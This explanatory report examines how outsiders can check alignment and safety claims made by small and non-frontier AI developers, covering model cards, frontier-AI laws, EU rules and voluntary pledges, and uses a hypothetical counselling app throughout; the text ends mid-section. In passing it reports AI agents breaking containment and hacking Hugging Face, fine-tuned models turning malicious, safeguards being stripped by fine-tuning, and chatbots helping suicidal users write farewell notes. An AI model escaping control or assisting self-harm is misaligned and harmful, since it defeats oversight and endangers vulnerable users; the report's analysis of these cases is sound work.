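# Verifying alignment claims from small and non-frontier AI developers

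## Who are the small and non-frontier developers, and what do they claim?

An alignment claim is a developer's statement that its AI model behaves as intended, is safe or follows stated values, or that the way it built the model ensures this. Public argument about such claims mostly concerns a few large laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but most developers are much smaller. *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing which models descend from which, reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosted 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, including 441,895 labelled for text generation.

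Many of the people behind these models are non-frontier developers, meaning they aren't covered by the laws and pledges written for the makers of the most capable models, usually because their computing or revenue is below some threshold. Most of what they upload is hardly used. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), reported Hugging Face's finding that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. But Hugging Face (2026) found that independent developers, who have no company or institution behind them, accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022.

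### Some basic terms

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because the standard definition of open-source AI requires information about training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with that information.

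Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a task. *PsychoSafe* (2026) used only 7,019 examples to teach a model to turn down risky requests in a psychologically informed way.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the thresholds of 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's law. Fine-tuning it on 7,000 examples of a thousand tokens each adds about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly one two-millionth of the original total. Compute is therefore a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour.

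A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its purpose, training, tests and limits. Model cards vary greatly in quality. A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, which are all that an ordinary chatbot user can access. A white-box test also examines or alters the model's parameters or internal activity. Anyone with the hardware can run a white-box test on an open-weight model, but running one on a closed model requires the developer's cooperation.

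### Five kinds of developer

Some startups train their own models from scratch. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Thinking Machines Inkling* that the model has 975 billion parameters, and that the company concedes it is not the best available and offers it for other firms to fine-tune. "Small" is relative here, since such a startup can be tiny compared with Google and still own a model that few universities could afford to run. Whether a given law covers the startup depends on how much compute it used.

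Open-source research groups publish their training data and code as well as the model weights. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland did this for a national model it trained on public supercomputers. Outsiders can therefore check the consortium's claims about its data against the data itself.

Makers of derivative models, who fine-tune, merge or compress models trained by others, are far more numerous. Unsloth, a community account on Hugging Face, publishes compressed versions of popular models and versions ready for fine-tuning. Other people then build on these uploads, which are the third-largest source of further derivatives after Alibaba's Qwen family and Google's models, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. The same report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen in August 2026, while Alibaba gave Fortune (2026) a figure of more than 300,000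 that month. Such gaps are probably due partly to differences in what is counted. In the spring, Hugging Face's number rose from 113,000 to over 200,000 when it included every model that merely carried a Qwen tag. But parentage is also poorly recorded. *modelDNA* (2026) says it rests "almost entirely on the honor system" and cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

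A company can also build a product on another firm's model without training anything. It writes instructions, adds filters and pays for each use. One such company makes a plush cat that runs on ChatGPT. Antipov (2026) reported in *Изнасилования, массовые казни и возрастной ценз от трех лет* that large retailers pulled the cat from their shelves in November 2026. The toymaker answers to parents for what the cat tells their children, although OpenAI trained the model and controls its weights.

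Finally, some projects have a political, religious or ethical mission, and the values in their systems are the main thing they offer users. The brothers Peter and Thomas Cooney founded Acutis AI to answer questions based on Catholic teaching instead of the ethical frameworks that many mainstream systems use, according to Catholic Standard's *As Church weighs AI's future, brothers behind Acutis AI urge Catholics*.

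These kinds overlap. Slingshot AI, a New York startup that has raised $93 million, sells Ash, an app that people talk to about their troubles. Slingshot also did a good deal of training to make Ash, starting from someone else's weights. Nebius, the cloud company that rents Slingshot its computers, mentions a "Qwen3-235B backbone" in *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*.

### Five types of claim

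Developers of every kind make claims of five broad types, and each type calls for its own evidence.

| Type | Typical wording | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | "refuses harmful requests" | Failure rates on published prompts, with the number of trials and the exact version of the model |
| Process | "red-teamed by experts" | Who the testers were, how long they spent, what they tried and found, and what the developer then changed |
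| Origin | "trained only on licensed data" | The data or a sample of it, the licences or consent forms, training records, and the name of every model that contributed |
| Organisation | "safety comes before profit" | The company's charter, the names of those who can stop a release, and cases in which they did |
| Values | "neutral" | A written standard for what the word means, and tests of whether the model meets it |

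Behaviour claims are the easiest for an outsider to check, because a black-box test is often enough to start, but the results depend heavily on the test conditions. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) gave Ash's model ten prompts about suicide and self-harm, a hundred times each, and rated 0.4% of the replies as potentially harmful. When they followed up with "This is for a presentation", the figure rose to 10%. A statement that the model "refuses harmful requests" leaves it unclear which of these results it refers to.

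Process claims can be true and still reveal little. For example, a company can hire excellent red-teamers, who deliberately attack a model to find its failures, and then fix none of them. Companies normally keep the list of failures private, along with the minutes and contracts that would help check claims about the organisation.

Origin claims are hard to verify because a model's outputs seldom reveal where its training data came from, and one model's output often becomes another's training data. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, call this a problem of hidden heritage, in which users cannot tell whether a model's way of refusing, or its moral outlook, came from another system. In *PsychoSafe*, for example, people wrote the replies in the training set, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model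 from OpenAI, wrote the reasoning that precedes each reply. The paper discloses this, but a product's marketing page might well omit it.

Before testing a claim about a model's values, evaluators need a standard for judging its answers. For example, an answer that follows Catholic teaching on marriage counts in favour of Acutis AI's claim, but would count against a claim that a model is neutral.

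### False, unsupported or too vague

A claim is false if the evidence contradicts it. It is unsupported if it may well be true but the developer has offered nothing that would let others check. Some claims are too vague to be either, because no observation would settle them. A false claim needs a correction, an unsupported one needs evidence, and a vague one needs the developer to explain what it means before anyone tests it. Chae and colleagues found many vague statements in the safety sections of model cards, such as the warning that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested the model or when it fails.

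Some claims are hard to classify. In slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, Slingshot AI describes itself as "The first foundation model for psychology". If a foundation model must be one that its developer trained from scratch, the Qwen backbone counts heavily against this description. If the term also covers a general model with extensive extra training on psychotherapy data, the description may be fair. The term has no agreed meaning, and a customer could easily take it to mean that Slingshot trained the model from scratch.

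Nebius also reports that Ash identified moments of risk "with 100% accuracy" in a study by New York University and Slingshot, but does not give the number of cases, which is needed to interpret that figure. In the later study by Stamatis and colleagues, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six that involved suicide or self-harm. Ash had pointed the user to crisis services in all six, but six successes out of six are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 54%. A wider search of 20,000 conversations, with an AI judge selecting which ones clinicians would read, found three about self-harm in which the user got no crisis resources.

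Three known failures in 20,000 conversations is a decent result, and it is more informative than "100%" because it comes with a method and a count. It is still Slingshot's own claim, since four of the six authors work for the company. The transcripts are private, for good reasons, so outsiders can't read them to check the count.

### A hypothetical counselling company

The running example is a made-up company that downloads an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters, fine-tunes it into a counselling assistant, and sells access through an app. Its website claims that the assistant "never encourages self-harm" and that the company trained it only on consented data. This is an ordinary business, roughly Slingshot's with a much smaller model.

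"Never encourages self-harm" is a very strong behaviour claim, because a single bad reply makes it false. No finite number of good replies can prove it, so testing can at best show that failures are rarer than some stated rate. The word "encourages" is also ambiguous. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI safety gaps*, reported that leading models had become less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, but that most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes, even when the user's distress was apparent. The counselling company has to decide whether polishing a farewell note counts as encouragement before anyone can check its claim.

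The consent claim is an origin claim, and whether it is true depends on what "trained" covers. The company may hold a signed form for every transcript it used in fine-tuning, but it did not choose the trillions of tokens that went into the base model and may have no way to find out what they were. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The claim could therefore be true of the fine-tuning but unsupported for the model as a whole. If the base developer trained on text gathered from the open web, as is common, the claim is almost certainly false for the whole model.

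The company also cannot rely on the base model's safety record. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. Counselling transcripts are much milder training data than insecure code, and their effect may be small or even helpful. But the earlier tests used different weights, so the company would have to run them again to know.

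### Who relies on such claims

The harm a false alignment claim does depends partly on the model's capability, but also on who believes the claim and what they then use the model for. A model with 8 billion parameters is far behind the leading systems at mathematics or hacking, but it can still say the wrong thing to someone who is thinking about suicide.

The people most obviously affected by the counselling company are its users. Stamatis and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of people with mental health conditions reported turning to language models for help. Disclaimers do not keep the most vulnerable away. Slingshot warns website visitors that Ash "isn't built for crisis situations", yet about one in a hundred of the randomly chosen conversations involved suicide or self-harm.

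Parents are in a similar position with toys, and their children cannot judge a claim. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 safety report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), two of them gave sexually explicit answers and told the researchers where to find dangerous items, and their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. A parent who tries a toy for only five minutes would probably miss these failures.

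Other developers also rely on these claims. Those who pick a base model usually trust its model card, and a mistake in the card can pass to every model derived from it. Regulators hear these claims too. In its slides, Slingshot argues that the benefits of access to apps like Ash "outweigh residual, low risk", and that existing guidance for general wellness products should apply. Much of the evidence on whether the risk is low comes from Slingshot itself.

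Small models also reach a lot of people. According to Hugging Face figures reported by 华尔街见闻, among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. Hugging Face warns that automated systems inflate the count for small models, so the true gap in use is narrower. Close outside scrutiny tends to go to developers of large models. For its study of mental health conversations, Transluce worked directly with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which supplied anonymised patterns from a week of real chats.

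## Which laws and pledges reach these developers?

Lawmakers, like outside testers, have concentrated on the largest developers. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. As of December 2026 only California's is in force; New York's and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators deliberately excluded nearly every developer described above from all three. In the findings of California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature gives "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim. It adds that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that California might then need another law.

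Some other rules do apply to small developers. Most of them depend on what a product does or what went into it, regardless of the size of the training run.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three laws share a two-tier template. A frontier developer is one that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue alone doesn't qualify a company for either tier, so a bank that fine-tunes a small chatbot isn't covered, however much it earns.

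| Duty | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Those that also exceed $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes (in Illinois from 2028) |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
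| Make no misleading statement about following the framework | No | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | Illinois only, from 2028 |
| Pay civil penalties for violations | No | Up to $1 million each in California; up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois |

Developers in the lower tier must publish a transparency report that gives only a web address, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, none of which is evidence of how the model behaves. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification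 of model claims".

The lower tier probably includes few companies, since it requires a great deal of computing power but modest sales. A startup like Thinking Machines Lab could end up there. If its Inkling model used all 975 billion parameters to process every token, training would pass 10²⁶ operations at about 17 trillion tokens. But many models of that size use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes the total much lower.

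A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably doesn't become a frontier developer. The California and New York definitions depend on how much computing power the company itself used or intended to use. Illinois's shorter definition most likely leads to the same result.

New York's governor signed the state's law in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Older descriptions of the law can therefore mislead. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, still attributes to New York a test of $100 million in computing costs and a threshold of 100 victims, but neither is in the amended text. That text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches California's definitions almost word for word and exempts academic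 research at the state's accredited universities.

Connecticut uses the same two thresholds in a narrower law that protects whistleblowers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In July 2026 the firm knew of no federal challenge to the California or New York laws. It thought Illinois's law was more exposed to a challenge because of its audit requirement.

### Bans on misleading statements

All three statutes forbid every frontier developer, large or not, to make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks its frontier models pose or how it manages those risks. A second ban applies only to large frontier developers and forbids misleading statements about following their own safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

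A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue breaks the law if it lies about catastrophic risk, but it faces no civil penalties under these statutes, which impose them only on large frontier developers. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection, may still apply. California and Illinois also forbid any frontier developer to retaliate against safety staff who report violations, but New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*.

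The bans also cover few of the claims that developers make. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The bans would not apply to a false claim that a model "never encourages self-harm", even if OpenAI made it, because the claim is not about that kind of risk.

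Incident reporting has similar limits. OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, but the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their non-frontier models, but does not require it. Developers who have only non-frontier models have no duty to report anything.

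### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets much lower thresholds. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 to anyone who places such a model on the European market, whatever their revenue. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. This figure is only indicative, and a model above it that can only transcribe speech, for example, does not count as general-purpose.

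Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also decide that a model below this threshold poses a systemic risk, considering factors such as its number of users.

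Open-source providers are partly exempt. If they publish the model's weights and details of its architecture and use, they don't have to supply the documentation for regulators or the information for downstream companies. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, and they lose the exemption entirely if the model poses a systemic risk. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under the guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or sets a special condition for companies with very many users. Meta's Llama licences have included a special condition for such companies.

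This exemption is awkward for makers of derivative models, who mostly start from free downloads. The Act doesn't entitle a company that builds on an open-source model to the information that a closed model's provider would have to give it, so the company has to rely on whatever the model card contains.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original. If they cannot find out how much that was, the cutoff is one third of the relevant compute threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. The new provider's documentation and training summary need to cover only the modification.

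The Act does not exempt model providers for being small. Its recitals call for simpler ways for small firms and startups to comply, and the Commission's template for the training summary includes a simpler option. Providers normally have to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by volume of content, but small firms only have to list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so many popular base models may still lack a training summary. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, dealt mainly with the timetable for high-risk systems and relief for mid-sized companies. It would have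 left both compute thresholds unchanged.

A separate part of the Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Since August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. The Act also prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Both rules apply to companies of any size.

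### China and South Korea

China regulates generative AI services offered to the public, whatever the size of the training run. Under measures in force since August 2023, providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. A company that only calls another firm's filed model through an API can usually complete a simpler registration instead.

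The technical standard behind the filing, published in 2024, requires the developer to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Small Chinese developers therefore face a numerical test of behaviour before launch, which none of the laws above requires. However, the state decides what counts as good behaviour, and the standard's list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". Outsiders can see that a service is on the public register, but the register doesn't include the test results.

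South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026 and combines the two approaches. Its safety duties for the most powerful models start at 10²⁶ operations, as in California. But any business that offers a generative AI product must tell users in advance that the product uses AI and label its output. Companies whose systems play a serious part in fields such as health care, hiring or lending have further duties, including risk management and human oversight. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year on fines.

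### Voluntary pledges

The pledges cover even fewer developers than the laws. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, as Open Philanthropy noted. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework stating the level at which it would consider severe risks intolerable and what it would do to stay below that level.

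Some signatories were startups, such as Inflection and Magic, and several have never had a leading model. But the list includes no developer whose main business is adapting other developers' models. Alibaba, whose Qwen family is the most popular starting point for such work, is also missing.

Only six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026: Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). They made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral did not sign, nor did any Chinese or small developer.

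Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call in November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the signatories, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk (Élysée, 2026, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the pledge was too weak.

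A missing signature is weak evidence about a small developer, because these pledges concern frontier models and severe risks, and nobody seems to have asked the makers of counselling apps to join. A signature would also be weak evidence for most of such a company's claims, since the company could keep every promise in the Seoul text and still have a chatbot that handles a suicidal user badly.

### What the counselling company owes

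If the developer of the 8-billion-parameter base model trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb given earlier puts the total at about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The company then fine-tunes on 100 million tokens, equivalent to 50,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

Fine-tuning has added one part in 150,000 to the computing used to train the original model. The total is still about 140 times below the American threshold and 14 times below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but it is seven times above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. To become a provider of a general-purpose model itself, the company would have to use a third of the original computing, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations, and it has used one fifty-thousandth of that. At this model size, it would need to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens, far more than all existing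 counselling transcripts contain.

Two Californian laws outside the frontier template, both in force since January 2026, matter more to this company. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training data. It has no compute threshold and also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user. Their operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services, and must publish its details.

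| Rule | Developer of the base model | Counselling company |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Copyright policy and training summary; also technical documentation and information for downstream companies, unless the release is open-source | Nothing |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Nothing, unless the Commission designates the model | Nothing |
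| EU rules for chatbots | Nothing for the model alone | Tell users that they are talking to an AI |
| California's AB 2013 | Summary of training data, probably even for a free download | Summary of training data |
| California's SB 243 | Nothing for the model alone | Published suicide-prevention protocol, if the assistant counts as a companion |

The table assumes that each developer offers its product in the place concerned. That may not hold in Illinois, where a 2025 law bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Whether the company can sell its assistant there may depend on whether the assistant counts as therapy or as general wellness support.

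These rules help an outsider partly check the company's claim that it trained only on consented data. The company's own summary under AB 2013 should describe the transcripts and state whether they include personal information. The base developer's EU summary, once it exists, should show whether the base model was trained on scraped web pages. Neither document would prove that any particular client signed a consent form.

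The rules in the table help much less with verifying a claim like "never encourages self-harm". Under SB 243, an outsider can read the company's protocol, and from July 2027 operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. But a protocol is only evidence about process, and the number of referrals doesn't show how many users should have been referred. None of the rules requires the company to publish a failure rate.

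Slingshot's real case looks much the same. Alibaba reports that it trained Qwen3-235B on 36 trillion tokens and that the model uses 22 billion parameters for each token, which gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. This is roughly half the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a twentieth of the American threshold. If Ash is built on that model, Slingshot would have had to train it on some 12 trillion more tokens to become a general-purpose provider under the EU's one-third rule.

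### Compute as a marker of the frontier

The 10²⁶ threshold may also miss some of the models it was meant to cover. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, said on X in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that many took far fewer and that people tend to overestimate Anthropic's computing, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

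SB 53 covers Anthropic as a company if even one of its models is above the 10²⁶ threshold. But the transparency report and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk apply only to frontier models, so a leading Claude model below the threshold could fall outside both. It is unclear how many do, because McCandlish was describing single training runs, while the statute also counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the two totals could differ considerably. The EU is less exposed to this problem because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate models below it.

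The disclosure makes it less safe to assume that a smaller developer below the threshold is far behind the frontier. If Anthropic can advance the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a well-run startup might get close to it without ever legally becoming a frontier developer. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who argues that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, so a measure of how well a model predicts text is better than compute alone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's results on that measure but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

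Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a model crosses the legal threshold. If they have been overestimating the size of training runs at one of the world's most closely watched companies, their guesses about an obscure startup are unlikely to be better. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the design decisions that California still faces.

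Lowering the compute threshold would be a poor way to reach the counselling company. The company's own 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations take less than a day on one high-end graphics card, so a threshold low enough to cover the company would also cover many hobbyists.

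## What do developers publish when no rule requires it?

Apart from a summary of its training data and perhaps a suicide-prevention protocol, the counselling company chooses what outsiders can read. For an open-weight model, this is usually the model card. On Hugging Face, whoever uploads the model writes the card as a text file. The standard template has a section for bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave it empty.

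### What popular model cards contain

Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They recorded whether each had a model card, a licence and an acceptable use policy, which lists what users must not do with the model.

| Published with the model | Models (of 500) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
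| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

They also searched the cards for keywords in twelve risk categories from a framework by the US standards agency NIST. Keywords on information security appeared for 288 models, those on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers for 256, and those on harmful bias for 183. Chae and colleagues then used the number of keywords as a measure of the documentation's depth and compared it with downloads. They found no meaningful relationship, with downloads accounting for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² < 0.01). Keyword counts were more closely related to the developer. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many keywords, and Qwen's few.

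This result covers a narrow range of popularity, since all 500 models are among the most downloaded of more than three million. A model with fifty downloads may well have a much less detailed card than a popular one.

The figure for acceptable use policies depends on how Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, are classified. Alibaba has a usage policy for them, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Counting it would roughly double the figure, to 40%. These policies are rules for users, not evidence about the model. For example, a ban on using a model for medical advice doesn't show how the model responds when asked for it.

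### What the cards leave out

One of Chae and colleagues' two main complaints about the cards is that the safety statements are too vague to check. They seldom name a repeatable test or say whether the model got worse under pressure, such as in role-play or a conversation that escalates over several turns.

The other complaint is hidden heritage, the lack of information about which other models shaped a model's behaviour. A developer can have another company's model write training examples or score answers, or can train its own model to imitate the other one, without copying any weights. If a large commercial chatbot wrote the counselling assistant's training examples, and that chatbot tends to give a hotline number and end the conversation, the assistant may do the same. A tester who knew about the connection would check for this.

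Chae and colleagues do not count how many cards have either fault, and their keyword counts cannot be used to estimate it. Their keyword list includes everyday words such as "environment", "child" and "synthetic". "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, the two most common categories, so a card that only advertises a model's "coding capabilities" scores in both. But the list omits "jailbreak", "refusal" and "red team", so a card with a careful table of jailbreak results could score low. Keyword counts also cannot show whether a card's statements are true.

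*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded how well 100 Hugging Face model cards covered each topic, marking it as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and the rest had nothing on it. The paper also found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, which makes it hard to compare cards automatically.

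Longer technical reports have gaps too. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation for the most downloaded 2025 release from each of ten popular developers of open-weight language models.

| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
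| Testing what happens when someone tampers with the model | 1 (OpenAI's gpt-oss) |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing copies and derivatives | 0 |

Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, and they did not judge how good the reported safeguards were. Two of the six developers that mentioned data selection wrote no more than three sentences about it.

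The lack of tampering tests is a problem for anyone who makes derivative models. Casper and colleagues note that even well-meant fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a fairly safe model, and that attackers have often undone safeguards within dozens of training steps. At 32 transcripts per step, the counselling company's 50,000 transcripts would take more than 1,500 steps. The safeguards may survive, since the transcripts aren't designed to remove them, but the base developer has probably published nothing that would help the company estimate the risk.

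### How smaller companies score on transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Harder questions probably explain some of the fall, since 55 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

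The smaller companies in the index differ widely in their scores. AI21 Labs and Writer, which sells models to businesses, ranked just behind IBM, which led with 95 points. AI21's score had risen from 25 in 2023 to 66. Mistral and the image company Midjourney were near the bottom with xAI, and neither earned any of the 34 points for information about data, computing and other resources. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes these differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

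A company can score well on this index without publishing much about its model's behaviour. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Writer did not, despite its high overall score. Only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests.

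Rankings also depend heavily on what the index counts. Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 out of 100, while Mamirov and colleagues gave it about 80%. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on how complete the public documentation of 50 models was, and gave 45% of the weight to critical risks and safety evaluation. Wan and colleagues gave about a third of the weight to the resources used to build the model. The two teams may also have looked at different versions of xAI's Grok. Smaller providers scored between 40% and 65% on Mamirov and colleagues' scale.

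AI agents, which carry out tasks for users with little supervision, come with even less safety information. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 widely used agents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. They found all eight kinds for Anthropic's Claude Code, but only one for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI. When they invited the companies to correct their entries, only four sent substantive comments.

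One entry shows how little a customer can learn from a process claim. HubSpot, which makes marketing and sales software, reports that a firm called PacketLabs tried to break into its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. The test may have been excellent, but without those details a customer can't tell how long PacketLabs spent on it or whether HubSpot fixed what it found.

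None of these surveys would include the counselling company. The agent index leaves out products for a single field, and it includes an agent only if the agent attracts heavy public interest or its developer is worth at least $1 billion or belongs to certain industry groups. Wan and colleagues cover prominent companies and exclude nonprofit and academic developers. Chae and colleagues cover only the 500 most downloaded models. The smaller companies in this research are therefore mostly well-funded and well-known. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that smaller agents may follow different patterns.

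### A vague safety statement and a checkable one

The counselling company could describe its safety testing in very different ways. Both of the following statements are invented. The first is vague:

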